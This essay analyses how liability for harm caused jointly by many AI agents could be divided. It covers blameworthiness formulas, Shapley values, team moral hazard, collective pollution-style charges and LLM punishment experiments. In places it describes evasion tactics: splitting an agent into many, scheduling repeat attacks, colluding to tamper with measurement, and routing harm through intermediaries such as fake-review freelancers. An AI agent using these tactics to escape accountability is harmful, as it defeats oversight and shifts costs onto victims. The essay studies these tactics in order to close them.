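Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a different measure in 2018, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restate in a slightly simpler form. An agent's blameworthiness, compared with something else it could have done, is

δ × (N − c)/N.

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the harm was with its action than with the alternative. The alternative's extra cost is c, and N is a number larger than any such cost that determines how much cost excuses the agent. If the agent had several alternatives, the formula uses the one that gives the highest result.

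Suppose an agent sends 60 requests at once, believing this has a 90% chance of crashing the service. Spreading them over a minute would have cut the chance to 10%, so δ is 0.8. If the delay would have cost its user 50 and N is 200, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 × 150/200, or 0.6. If N were 1,000, it would be 0.76. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let N depend on the situation, so a court would have to choose it.

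The cost discount excuses people who could have prevented a harm only at an extreme cost, such as their own lives. Using it to set penalties can weaken deterrence, because the cost of holding back is often the gain b that the agent would forgo. Take a harm of 60,000 that investigators are certain to trace, with δ at 0.8 and N at 100,000. If holding back costs the agent 10,000, the penalty is 43,200 and the agent holds back. If holding back costs 40,000, the penalty drops to 28,800 and the agent goes ahead. Without the discount, the penalty would have been 48,000 and the agent would have held back. A court could avoid this problem by refusing to count lost profit as an excuse.

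The formula also takes somebody's beliefs as an input. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he can drive safely, but whom we blame because he ought to have known better. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, hold AI systems to a similar standard. They consider a system, which might be grading essays, that decides alone when it is confident and asks a human when it isn't. If it makes a wrong decision without asking, they hold both the AI and the designer of its rule for asking responsible, even if the human would have made the same mistake. Under the but-for test, the AI would not be responsible in that case. But the AI can't know beforehand when a human would do better, so penalising every mistake it makes without asking gives it a more consistent reason to ask. Qi and colleagues don't quantify how responsibility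 is split between the AI and the designer.

### From a group's blame to each agent's share

Agents' beliefs can also clear all of them of blame for a harm they cause together. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is nearly sure that at least ten others will overfish, so he thinks his own choice makes almost no difference, and he overfishes too. The fish die out as expected, but because δ is close to 0 for every fisherman, none of them is to blame.

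Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by first calculating the whole group's blame. They compare how likely the harm was with how likely it would have been if the group had coordinated, and discount the difference more the harder it would have been to coordinate. The group's blame is close to 0 if no two fishermen share a language, and high if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

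AI agents can often coordinate with little effort. The roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board before and during the attack on Hugging Face could have used it to agree not to attack. On this measure, an operator can reduce its agents' blame by preventing them from communicating. Blocking communication is desirable if the agents would use it to plan an attack, but not if they need it to avoid interfering with one another.

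To divide the group's blame among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the benefits of cooperation. Imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, and record how much each adds when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining. As a formula, agent i's share is

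Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The number of agents is n, the number in S is |S|, and v(S) is the blame of S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The case for this formula rests on three axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
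- **Symmetry:** giving the agents different names doesn't change what each one bears.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share is at least as large in the first case.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

Friedenberg and Halpern apply their method to a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of the five thought each other member had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise those chances by lobbying. Given her beliefs, the committee's blame is about 0.390 and her own share is 0.073. If changing her own vote had cost her 500 instead of 2,000, her share would have been 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have lobbied the others.

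Each of these numbers depends on one member's beliefs, and the shares are guaranteed to add up only if they are all based on the same beliefs. A court dividing a penalty would therefore have to pick one set of beliefs, such as what a reasonable agent would have believed.

The philosopher David Cooper would reject efficiency, the requirement that individual shares add up to the whole. In 1968 he compared a group's responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be credited to them one by one. This is a stronger objection to dividing moral blame than to dividing damages, since somebody has to pay damages whether or not responsibility is divisible. Courts sometimes postpone the division by letting the victim collect everything from one defendant, as in *Fairchild*. The shares then determine only what that defendant can try to recover from the others.

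### A case worked out in full

Suppose three agents with different operators are working on a hospital's network. Agent 3 has the password to the patient records, and agents 1 and 2 each have a way past the firewall. The records leak if agent 3 acts together with agent 1 or agent 2. All three act, and the leak costs 600,000.

Let v(S) be 1 if the agents in S are enough to cause the leak and 0 if they aren't. In each order of joining, one agent completes the leak:

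| Order of joining | Agent that completes the leak |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Agent 3 completes it in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Agents 1 and 2 have 1/6 each, so Agent 3 would pay 400,000 and the others 100,000 each.

A simpler measure of an agent's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that includes the agent and is enough to cause the leak. For every agent, that group is a pair, so each gets 1/2. Scaling these shares down so that they add up to the hospital's loss gives 200,000 each.

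The two measures disagree because the simpler one is based on a single group for each agent, so it doesn't reflect that agent 3 belongs to both pairs, while agents 1 and 2 can replace each other. Baier and colleagues favour the Shapley value because an agent that belongs to many such groups depends less on any particular partner and has more power over the outcome. The simpler measure is still useful because a 1/2 always means that the agent needed one partner, whereas a Shapley value of 1/6 can be interpreted only alongside the other shares in the same case.

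Baier and colleagues obtain the same two sets of numbers from a game in which the pairs are the smallest groups that could have *prevented* the harm. In the hospital case, by contrast, agent 3 could have prevented the leak alone, while agents 1 and 2 could have prevented it only if both had held back. The measure based on the smallest preventing group gives agent 3 a value of 1 and the others 1/2 each, the same as Chockler and Halpern's degrees. The Shapley value is the same whether we count groups that could cause the leak or groups that could have prevented it, so the parties don't need to agree on which to count.

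Baier and colleagues also differ from the causation tests when one agent acts just before another. If A crashes the booking service at 9:00 and B's batch arrives at 9:01, A is the only cause under NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition. Baier and colleagues would give each agent 1/2, because the service would have stayed up only if both had held back. They compare this to two assassins who shoot at the same moment without knowing about each other, and argue that we would hold both responsible even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first. Splitting responsibility is useful for deterrence because B took the same risk as A, but it also halves A's penalty.

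This approach can account for agents' influence on one another. In one example, four bystanders reach a car accident with three victims, and each bystander can help one victim. The first helps and the other three don't, so those three each bear 1/3 of the responsibility for the death that follows. But if the third's help would have led the fourth to help too, the third bears 2/3, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each. An AI agent whose behaviour others copy would also bear a larger share.

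### Agents that make many decisions

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams whose members act repeatedly. The loss they divide is the gap between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it did achieve. They prove that no method can have all four of these properties:

- efficiency, so that the shares add up to the loss;
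- symmetry, which here means equal blame for agents that contribute equally;
- invariance, which means no blame for an agent that adds nothing to what any group could have improved;
- performance monotonicity, which means that an agent never gets more blame for improving the team's result while the others' behaviour stays the same.

The Shapley value has the first three properties but lacks performance monotonicity, which matters most for deterrence. In a small example of this failure, agent 1 decides whether to keep a shared server running during maintenance, and agent 2 does the work carelessly. If the server is running, outsiders lose 60,000, but they would have lost nothing had agent 2 been careful. If the server is offline, they lose 40,000 in missed service however careful agent 2 is.

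If agent 1 keeps the server running, the loss is 60,000. Agent 1 alone could have saved 20,000 by taking the server offline, while agent 2 could have saved all 60,000 by being careful, with or without agent 1's help. Agent 1 therefore adds 20,000 to the savings if it is counted first and nothing if it is counted second, so its share is the average, 10,000. If agent 1 takes the server offline, the loss is 40,000. Neither agent could have reduced this loss alone, but together they could have avoided all of it, so each bears 20,000. Taking the server offline therefore cuts the loss by a third but doubles agent 1's share.

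| Method | Server running: agent 1 / agent 2 | Server offline: agent 1 / agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10,000 / 50,000 | 20,000 / 20,000 |
| Marginal contribution | 20,000 / 60,000 | 0 / 0 |
| Average participation | 16,667 / 30,000 | 6,667 / 6,667 |

Marginal contribution charges each agent for the loss it could have avoided alone. It rewards agent 1 for the better choice, but the charges total 80,000 for a loss of 60,000 in one case and nothing for a loss of 40,000 in the other. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation, which takes every possible group of agents, divides the loss that the group could have avoided equally among the members who matter to the outcome, and averages over the groups. The total charge never exceeds the loss, and the method also rewards agent 1 here. However, it leaves part of the loss unassigned, and it guarantees a lower charge for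 better behaviour only if the same agents matter before and after the change.

Their experiments show the same trade-off. In one, an agent moves a character across a grid towards a goal. A second agent predicts what the first will do and uses that prediction to decide whether to override its moves, but is penalised for each override. The second agent should get the least blame when its prediction is accurate. It did under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value. In another experiment, four agents had to coordinate to earn a reward. Under marginal contribution, they got too much blame when any one of them could have fixed the problem, and none when fixing it took two.

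Investigators usually have to estimate how agents behave. In these experiments, methods that treated the best estimate as the truth typically blamed an agent too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the least blame consistent with the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. This protects innocent agents, but total blame falls as the evidence gets worse, so an operator benefits from keeping poor records. The rule in *Summers v. Tice* has the opposite effect.

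An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition by planning to try again. In their later work on actual causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues describe an assassin who poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it at a second opportunity if the first attempt hadn't taken place. Two acts would have to change to save the victim, so the assassin's degree is 1/2 instead of the 1 it would be without the backup plan. An AI agent could get the same reduction by scheduling a script to repeat its attack if necessary. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving the agent's own backup acts out of the count.

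The choice of method greatly affects how responsibility is divided in practice. In one of the card games, with only five cards per player, a search found 19 combinations of changes and circumstances in which two partners who lost or drew would have won. As the method took more of these combinations into account, most of the responsibility moved from one partner to the other. Across the games, correcting causes that ignored what the agents knew, or that included unnecessary changes, altered the partners' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

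### When the harm is partly a matter of luck

Some probability of harm would remain even if every agent did its best to prevent it. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide only the part of the probability that the agents could have avoided. For each group of agents, they calculate how likely the harm is if the group's members behave as they did and all the other agents do their best to prevent it. They then apply the Shapley value to these probabilities to get each agent's share.

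In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes. They are certain to crash unless one of them stops. Car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time when it brakes, and car 2 fails 60% of the time. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. If only car 2 had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only car 1 had braked, 0.2. The shares are

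- car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

They add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk. Car 1 bears more because it had the better chance of stopping.

This seems fair once the cars are on the road, but it creates a bad incentive beforehand. If car 1's owner lets its brakes wear out until they also fail 60% of the time, each car's share becomes 0.32. The owner has then halved car 1's responsibility by making it more dangerous. Operators of AI agents could benefit in the same way from weak monitoring or a slow off switch. Investigators can fix this by starting the analysis earlier and counting the neglected brakes as one of the owner's choices, but then they have to decide how far back to look.

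Mu and Najib also consider agents that weigh their responsibility against their reward when choosing what to do. This is close to Becker's condition, with the degree of responsibility in place of the expected penalty. They show how to find combinations of strategies in which no agent would want to change its strategy alone.

### Do the shares deter?

When each agent acts once and investigators trace everyone, shares that add up to the full harm can deter an agent even if its own share is less than its gain. Suppose A and B can each crash the booking service, and the harm is 60,000 whether one or both do it. A would gain 40,000 and B would gain 10,000. If both go ahead, each pays 30,000, so B would lose money and holds back. A would then have to pay the whole 60,000, so it holds back too. Agents can't all profit from a harm unless their combined gain exceeds it, because together they pay for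 all of it. If their combined gain is less than the harm, at least one would do better by dropping out, provided that agents that don't act pay nothing.

Dividing the harm is also less likely to deter harmless use than charging every agent in full. Under full charging, the agent whose single request was worth 100 faced an expected charge of 3,000. Under the Shapley value, it would share the loss with at least 60 others and pay at most about 984. The chance of such a crash is one in twenty, so its expected charge is below 50 and it sends the request.

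If tracing isn't certain, a regulator has to divide each agent's share by that agent's probability of sanction. At a probability of 0.04, a share of 30,000 becomes a penalty of 750,000. Even an agent with a small share may then face a penalty it can't pay, in which case the argument that at least one agent will drop out no longer holds.

Qi and colleagues object that dividing blame by the Shapley value can assign the most blame to the agents that contribute most to a task. An operator might respond by giving its most capable agent less to do. The problem is smaller if the calculation separates an agent's contribution to the harm from its contribution to the useful work, but the same act often produces both.

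### Splitting one agent into two

An agent can reduce its Shapley value by splitting itself. Suppose again that A and B each send 60 requests in the same second, so each bears half the responsibility for the crash. Now A's operator replaces A with two agents, A1 and A2, which send 30 requests each. B can still crash the service alone, but A1 and A2 can crash it only together.

There are six orders in which A1, A2 and B can join. B completes the crash in every order except the two in which it comes last, so its share is 4/6, or 2/3. A1 and A2 each complete it in one of those two orders, so each has a share of 1/6. A's total has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the clinic received the same requests. A's operator pays 20,000 instead of 30,000, and B's operator pays the extra 10,000.

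Splitting A into more agents reduces its operator's bill further. If A splits into m agents that are all needed, B completes the crash unless it joins last, which happens in one of every m + 1 orders, so A's total share is 1/(m + 1). With sixty agents sending one request each, A's operator pays about 984 and B's pays about 59,016. B's operator can also split B into sixty agents, which returns both totals to 30,000 but leaves investigators with 120 agents to trace.

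Splitting an agent doesn't always reduce its total share of responsibility. If A1 and A2 could each crash the service alone, all three agents would bear 1/3, and A's total would rise to 2/3. The original split would also fail under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, because A1, A2 and B would each have a degree of 1/2, and A's operator would pay twice as much as before. But agents can lower that degree by recruiting others, as the crowd of 60 showed.

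The most direct reply is to combine all of an operator's agents before dividing the harm. A then has a share of 1/2 however many parts it uses. This works if investigators can trace the parts to one operator, but fails if the operator has registered each part under a different company. If the penalty is meant to reach the agents themselves, investigators would instead combine agents that share a goal, which is harder to establish than a shared operator. A regulator that combines agents also doesn't need to show that anyone split the work to avoid a penalty, which matters because operators often have good reasons to split work among agents with limited permissions.

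Another reply is to divide the harm by a measure that stays the same when an operator splits its work among more agents. If agents pay in proportion to the requests they send, A's operator pays 30,000 whether it uses one agent or sixty. This works for requests, pollution and other contributions that add up, but not for the hospital case, where one agent supplied a password and another a way past the firewall.

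### Finding out what every group would have done

To calculate the Shapley value exactly from its general formula, investigators need to know what every possible group of agents would have caused. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and 20 agents form more than a million. For the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the number of groups has 211 digits. Baier and colleagues show that checking whether one given group is responsible is manageable, so the difficulty is the number of groups. Mu and Najib's algorithm needs little memory, but it goes through every group, so its running time roughly doubles with each additional agent.

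Symmetry sometimes makes this calculation unnecessary. In the crowd of a hundred, every agent did the same thing, so each bears 1/100. Investigators can also estimate the shares by sampling orders at random. With 10,000 sampled orders, the typical error in agent 3's share of the hospital leak would be about half a percentage point. With the same sample size and 700 agents who each bear about 0.14%, the typical error would be roughly a quarter of each share.

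A faster calculation doesn't help if the causal model is wrong. Suppose agent 2's operator claims that the agent's way past the firewall was already closed when the records leaked. If the court agrees, only agents 1 and 3 could have caused the leak, and each bears half the responsibility. Agent 2's bill falls from 100,000 to nothing, agent 3's falls from 400,000 to 300,000, and agent 1's rises from 100,000 to 300,000. Two of the three operators therefore want the court to believe the claim, and the evidence may be in their own logs.

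Dividing responsibility for the harm among operators first reduces most of these problems. If three companies ran all 700 agents, a court would have only eight combinations of companies to consider, and could ask what would have happened without each company's agents instead of reconstructing hundreds of individual decisions. But the agents would then have no separate penalties to weigh, and investigators would need to know which companies were involved.

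## Can a group of agents be penalised without finding the culprit?

The Shapley value and the other formulas for dividing responsibility require a record of what each agent did, but often nobody has one. If ten agents slow down a public server through anonymous connections, its owner can measure the total damage but not how much each agent caused. A regulator could still penalise the whole group when the damage is high, in the hope that every member will take more care.

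### Why dividing the harm exactly doesn't work

Employers have a similar problem when they can see what a team produces but not how hard each member works. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) shows that no way of sharing out exactly what the team produces gives every member the right incentive. Border's (2004) notes on the article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, give a full proof, and a case with two agents shows the main idea.

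Suppose agents A and B have different operators and use the same server. Each agent can prevent 1,000 of damage to outsiders by taking care, which costs its operator 600. Both should take care, since the operators would together spend 1,200 to prevent 2,000 of damage. The regulator sees only the total damage and divides the bill for it between the operators.

With an equal split, taking care saves an operator 500 but costs it 600, so neither agent takes care. If A's operator pays 70% of the damage and B's pays 30%, A takes care but B doesn't. More complicated rules for dividing the damage fail too. If one agent is careless, the damage rises from 0 to 1,000, and the regulator can't tell which agent to blame. To make taking care worthwhile for both operators, each one's payment must therefore rise by at least 600, or 1,200 in total, but a rule that divides the damage exactly can raise the total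 by only 1,000.

An equal split would work here if care cost only 400. Holmström's result is more general because his agents choose how much care to take. At the best level, the last bit of care costs as much as it saves everyone combined. An agent that bears only part of the damage will take less care than that.

The solution is to let the payments add up to more or less than the damage. In Border's example, each team member receives a fixed sum if the team reaches the best output and nothing otherwise. The equivalent for A and B is to penalise each operator 700 whenever any damage occurs. If B takes care, carelessness by A would save A's operator 600 but lead to the 700 penalty, so A takes care too. But if B is careless, A's operator pays 700 whatever A does, so A has no reason to take care. Both agents may therefore end up careless.

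Someone outside the group must receive the extra money. It shouldn't be the victim, who would then profit from each harm.

Holmström's result can fail when agents dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that letting the payments differ from the output then doesn't always produce the best result. Dividing the output exactly among the agents can sometimes work if the contract punishes all but one of them after a bad outcome. Rasmusen calls this a "massacre" contract.

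An exact division can also work if the regulator can measure the outcome in enough separate ways. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, the number of measures must generally exceed the total number of separate choices the agents make, divided by one less than the number of agents. For ten agents that each choose only how much care to take, the regulator needs two measures. If each agent makes 50 separate choices, as an AI agent easily might, the regulator needs 56.

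### Charging every agent for the whole harm

Farms along a river create the same difficulty when their fertiliser and pesticides wash into the water. The regulator can measure the pollution and usually knows which farms might be responsible, but can't trace it to any one of them. The economist Karp explains that this rules out a standard Pigouvian tax, which charges each polluter for the harm that its own pollution does. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, proposes charging every suspected polluter according to the total instead. Polluter i pays

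tᵢ × (x − x̄), plus a fixed penalty kᵢ if x is above x̄.

Here x is the measured pollution, x̄ is a target and tᵢ is the rate per unit. When pollution is below the target, the first part becomes a payment to the polluter. The regulator can use either part or both. If every unit of pollution does the same damage, each polluter's rate should equal the full damage from one unit.

Suppose ten operators each run one agent on the public server. A careless agent does 1,000 of damage a day, and taking care costs its operator 300 a day. If the operators split the damage equally, taking care saves each operator only 100, so all ten agents are careless and the damage is 10,000 a day. If every operator pays for the total damage, taking care saves each operator 1,000 whatever the others do, so all ten agents take care and nobody pays a penalty. If one agent stays careless, the damage is 1,000 and the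 regulator collects 1,000 from each operator, or 10,000 in total.

Accidents could make this expensive for careful operators. If the server suffers an average of 2,000 of damage a day for unrelated reasons, every operator pays that much on average for harm it didn't cause. Setting a target of 2,000 fixes this, because operators then pay when damage is above the target and receive money when it is below. They break even on average, and care still saves each of them 1,000. But as Segerson notes, every operator gets credit for the whole improvement. On a day with 1,500 of damage, each operator receives 500 for the same improvement of 500, and the regulator pays out 5,000 in total.

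A fixed penalty avoids these payouts. Suppose one agent's care cuts the chance of exceeding the target from 30% to 20%. The penalty must then exceed 300/0.1, or 3,000. The same calculation applies to agents that investigators might blame by mistake, and the drawback is also the same, because operators pay even when every agent takes care. Here, each of the ten operators would pay about 600 a day on average.

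Charging the group removes the need for tracing, which was the weakest step in the earlier example of an agent secretly using other firms' servers. The regulator also doesn't need to tell operators how to take care, so each can use the cheapest method. But the regulator needs a list of everyone who might be responsible. This works for farms, which can't hide from the regulator, but an agent using a stolen account won't be on the list. Collective charges therefore suit a marketplace that registers its agents better than they suit the open internet.

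*A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* tested a related scheme on people in a laboratory. Teams compete, and the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. With suitable settings, this raised contributions almost to the best possible level. The payments balance, which doesn't contradict Holmström because the organiser sees a separate total for each team. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to Segerson's charge, under which each member pays for the whole group's harm.

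If the ten agents worked in two groups of five on separate servers, the group that did more damage could pay the other. Suppose members split their group's payment equally. Each extra 1,000 of damage would then have to cost the group more than 1,500 for a member to gain by spending 300 on care. But if the two groups agreed to be equally careless, neither would pay anything.

### Rewards and charges in multi-agent learning

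Developers who train several agents together also have to decide how to reward each one for a joint result. If every agent receives the team's total score, each has the right incentive, as under Segerson's charge. But the score also depends on what all the others do, so the training algorithm can't easily tell whether an agent's own behaviour helped. A difference reward removes much of this noise by comparing the result with what it would have been without the agent:

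Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i),

where G is the team's score. If damage counts as a negative score, a careless agent on the public server gets −1,000 and a careful one gets 0, even if the other nine are careless. The incentive is the same as with the total score, because nothing agent i does can change the second term.

To calculate the reward, the designer must know what would have happened without the agent. In a simulation, they can rerun the task without the agent, but the regulator of a river or a public server can't rerun events after a real harm.

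Like the but-for test, difference rewards fail when a harm has more causes than it needs. Agents A and B each sent enough requests to crash the clinic's booking service, so both would get a difference reward of zero. Segerson's charge gives neither agent a reason to stop alone, since it would still owe 60,000 if the other continued. But the charge does give them a reason to agree to stop, because they would save 120,000 between them.

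A designer who doesn't know how large a charge should be can have a program learn it. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models an agent whose actions affect another party, the principal. Before the agent acts, the principal offers it a payment for each possible action. The principal first experiments to learn which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer the agent towards the best result for both. If the agent explores and learns well enough, the average shortfall from that result shrinks towards zero.

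Payments in Helou's model can't be negative, so the principal rewards harmless actions instead of charging for harmful ones. This can create the same incentive, but the principal, who would suffer the harm, has to pay for the rewards. The method can find the right payment only if the principal sees what the agent does, so it can't identify an unknown culprit.

### Do AI agents police one another?

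Agents may be able to see one another's behaviour even when a regulator can't. If the whole group is penalised for a harm, its members also have a reason to stop one another from causing it.

Researchers often study this kind of policing with a public goods game. In each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. In some versions, players can then spend a token to take three away from another player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites experiments with people in which this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

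Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available language models. The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In three of the sizes, players that contributed more were punished more, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors. Simple revenge doesn't explain the punishment, because players that had just been punished weren't noticeably more likely to punish others in the next round.

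Calling the punishment a "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference, whereas the purchasing assistant Penny sometimes responded differently to a "fine" than to a "charge". Teo warns that the pattern of who got punished was unstable. The software also counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish, so the models may have punished more than was reported.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar effect in a wider range of models. With punishment available, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the tokens a player received each round. Contributions tended to fall furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

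An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents meet in groups of four for meals and split the bill. Each agent could order a cheap meal or an expensive one at the others' expense. The prompts gave each agent one of four strategies:

- order cheaply and punish those who don't
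- order cheaply and never punish
- order cheaply, and also punish agents that fail to punish others
- order expensively until punished, then order cheaply

In simulations by Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, agents could copy the strategy of a more successful agent after each meal. When the researchers specified that a punishment took three or six times as much from its target as from the punisher, the strategies that included punishment displaced the selfish one. When they left the model to set these amounts, the selfish strategy took over. They ran only six simulations and call the results preliminary.

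The results differ at least partly because Warnakulasuriya and colleagues told the agents whom to punish and how to respond to punishment, while the models in the 2026 studies had to decide for themselves whom to punish, and many chose badly. The Warnakulasuriya experiment shows that effective policing can spread by imitation once somebody has designed it. An operator that wants its agents to police one another should therefore give them explicit rules.

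Most of the models in these studies are far less capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so those agents may police one another better or worse than the models did. Small changes in the setup can also change the results substantially. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, reversing the order of the two actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

### Paying for what strangers do

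Collective penalties also penalise innocent agents. A penalty on every agent on the message board would have included the about 500 that didn't join the attack on Hugging Face. Agents would still have an incentive to take care, as long as their own carelessness would increase the expected penalty, but the penalty would be unfair to operators that did nothing wrong.

Good records can reduce this unfairness. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains that additional evidence is worth using only if it reveals more about what the agent did. If a reliable log shows that an agent took care, the group's total damage reveals nothing more about that agent's conduct, so a regulator should exempt its operator from the group's penalty. This would give operators a reason to keep reliable logs, as joint liability in court sometimes does.

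Operators may also leave the group. Suppose taking care would cost three of the ten operators 1,500 a day each, more than the 1,000 of damage each would prevent. Their agents therefore continue to cause 3,000 of damage a day. If the target is zero damage, every operator pays 3,000 a day, so a careful operator that earns 2,000 a day from its agent will leave. The server then loses a harmless user without any reduction in damage.

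Segerson notes that farmers can refuse the charge only by giving up farming, but an AI agent can move to another platform or keep using the same server without registering. Setting the target at 3,000 would give operators less reason to leave, because they would break even on average. But they could then register idle agents when they expected a quiet day and collect a payment for each.

A regulator could instead keep the charge as a threat. Segerson and Wu (2006) study voluntary pollution control backed by a threatened tax on total pollution. Innocent polluters don't pay the tax as long as the threat works. The polluters' cheapest combination of measures can be an equilibrium, but whether it is the only one depends on the tax's design and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively.

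Agents may also collude to hide the damage. If ten operators each owe the full 1,000, the group can save 10,000 by tampering with the measurement. If they can't tamper with it, collusion may make them too careful, because they would jointly spend up to 10,000 to prevent 1,000 of damage. Making groups compete also has risks. Holmström warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) models agents that share information the principal lacks. Because the agents in this model have limited liability, the principal must consider how the gains are divided among them.

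Finally, every operator must be able to pay for the whole group's harm. If a group does 1,000,000 of damage and the probability of sanction is 0.2, each operator owes 5,000,000. An operator with 2,000,000 can't pay, and insurance would be hard to buy. Most of the bill would depend on other operators whose agents the insurer can't inspect, so taking more care would barely lower an operator's premium.

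One insurer could cover the whole group and inspect every agent, but operators would have less reason to take care if the insurer paid for all the damage. In Holmström's example, a householder can help prevent a break-in but can't affect how much damage it does, so the insurer should charge a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest. The group's insurer could likewise charge each operator a fixed amount, as large as the fixed penalty above, whenever damage exceeded the target.

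## Can an agent escape blame by acting through others?

A regulator that penalises a whole group needs a list of its members, and an agent that gets others to do its harmful work may not be on the list. Anyone or anything through which an agent brings about a harm is an intermediary. Suppose an AI agent that markets a hotel wants to damage a rival with false reviews. It could use four kinds of intermediary:

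- a person who doesn't know the purpose, such as a freelancer who posts the reviews believing that real guests wrote them
- a person who does know, such as a freelancer who takes money to invent them
- another AI agent, which invents them after receiving an instruction to improve the hotel's standing against its rival
- an ordinary commercial service, which publishes posts for thousands of customers without reading them

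The deceived freelancer has little to hide and will probably tell investigators who hired them. The paid freelancer would have to admit their own part, so they have a reason to keep quiet unless prosecutors offer leniency. The second AI agent may have stopped running, in which case the instruction survives only if somebody logged it. The commercial service has customer records but may not release them without a court order.

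Agents usually delegate for reasons other than avoiding blame. A marketing agent may use a writing agent because it writes better. If the writing agent decides on its own to invent reviews, investigators will find the same evidence as if the marketing agent had planned it. A penalty for using another agent to avoid blame can discourage only harm that the delegating agent planned.

### What each link does to the penalty

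Suppose each time investigators find one party in a chain, they have a 70% chance of identifying whoever instructed it. If four links separate the visible act from the agent that started it, their chance of identifying that agent is 0.7^4, or about 24%. The penalty needed to deter the act therefore rises about fourfold.

| Links | Chance of tracing the chain | Required penalty, compared with acting directly |
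|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 4.2 |

These chances multiply with the chances of noticing, proving and collecting. In the example of the agent that secretly used other firms' servers, p was already 0.04. Four links would cut p to about 0.0096 and raise the threshold from 2,500,000 to about 10,400,000, five times what a court could seize from the agent's account.

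The number of links in a chain of agents matters less than how hard the least traceable link is to trace. Investigators who can trace each of four links 95% of the time have an 81% chance of tracing the whole chain, but only a 5% chance with a one-link chain if they can trace that link 5% of the time. If one company hosts every agent in the chain and keeps complete logs, investigators may be able to trace the whole chain in a single search.

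Intermediaries also put the first agent at risk, because they can refuse and report the request. Suppose an agent would gain 1,000 from a harmful act but would certainly be penalised 1,200 for doing it directly, so it doesn't. If it acts through a freelancer and investigators trace the act back to it 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 840 and the agent gains 160 on average. But suppose 30% of freelancers refuse and report the request, and the request carries the same penalty as the act. The agent's expected gain from freelancers who agree is then 0.7 × 160, or 112, and its expected loss from those who refuse is 0.3 × 1,200, or 360. Even if only a third of the refusers reported the request, the expected loss would be 120, slightly more than the gain.

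### Blame falls on whoever chose last

Acting through somebody else can reduce punishment even when everyone knows who did what. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four with 20 points to share. One player, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or could keep 9, give 9 to a second player and give 1 to each of the other two. The dictator could also leave this choice to the second player, who would gain equally from the unfair split. One of the two remaining players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

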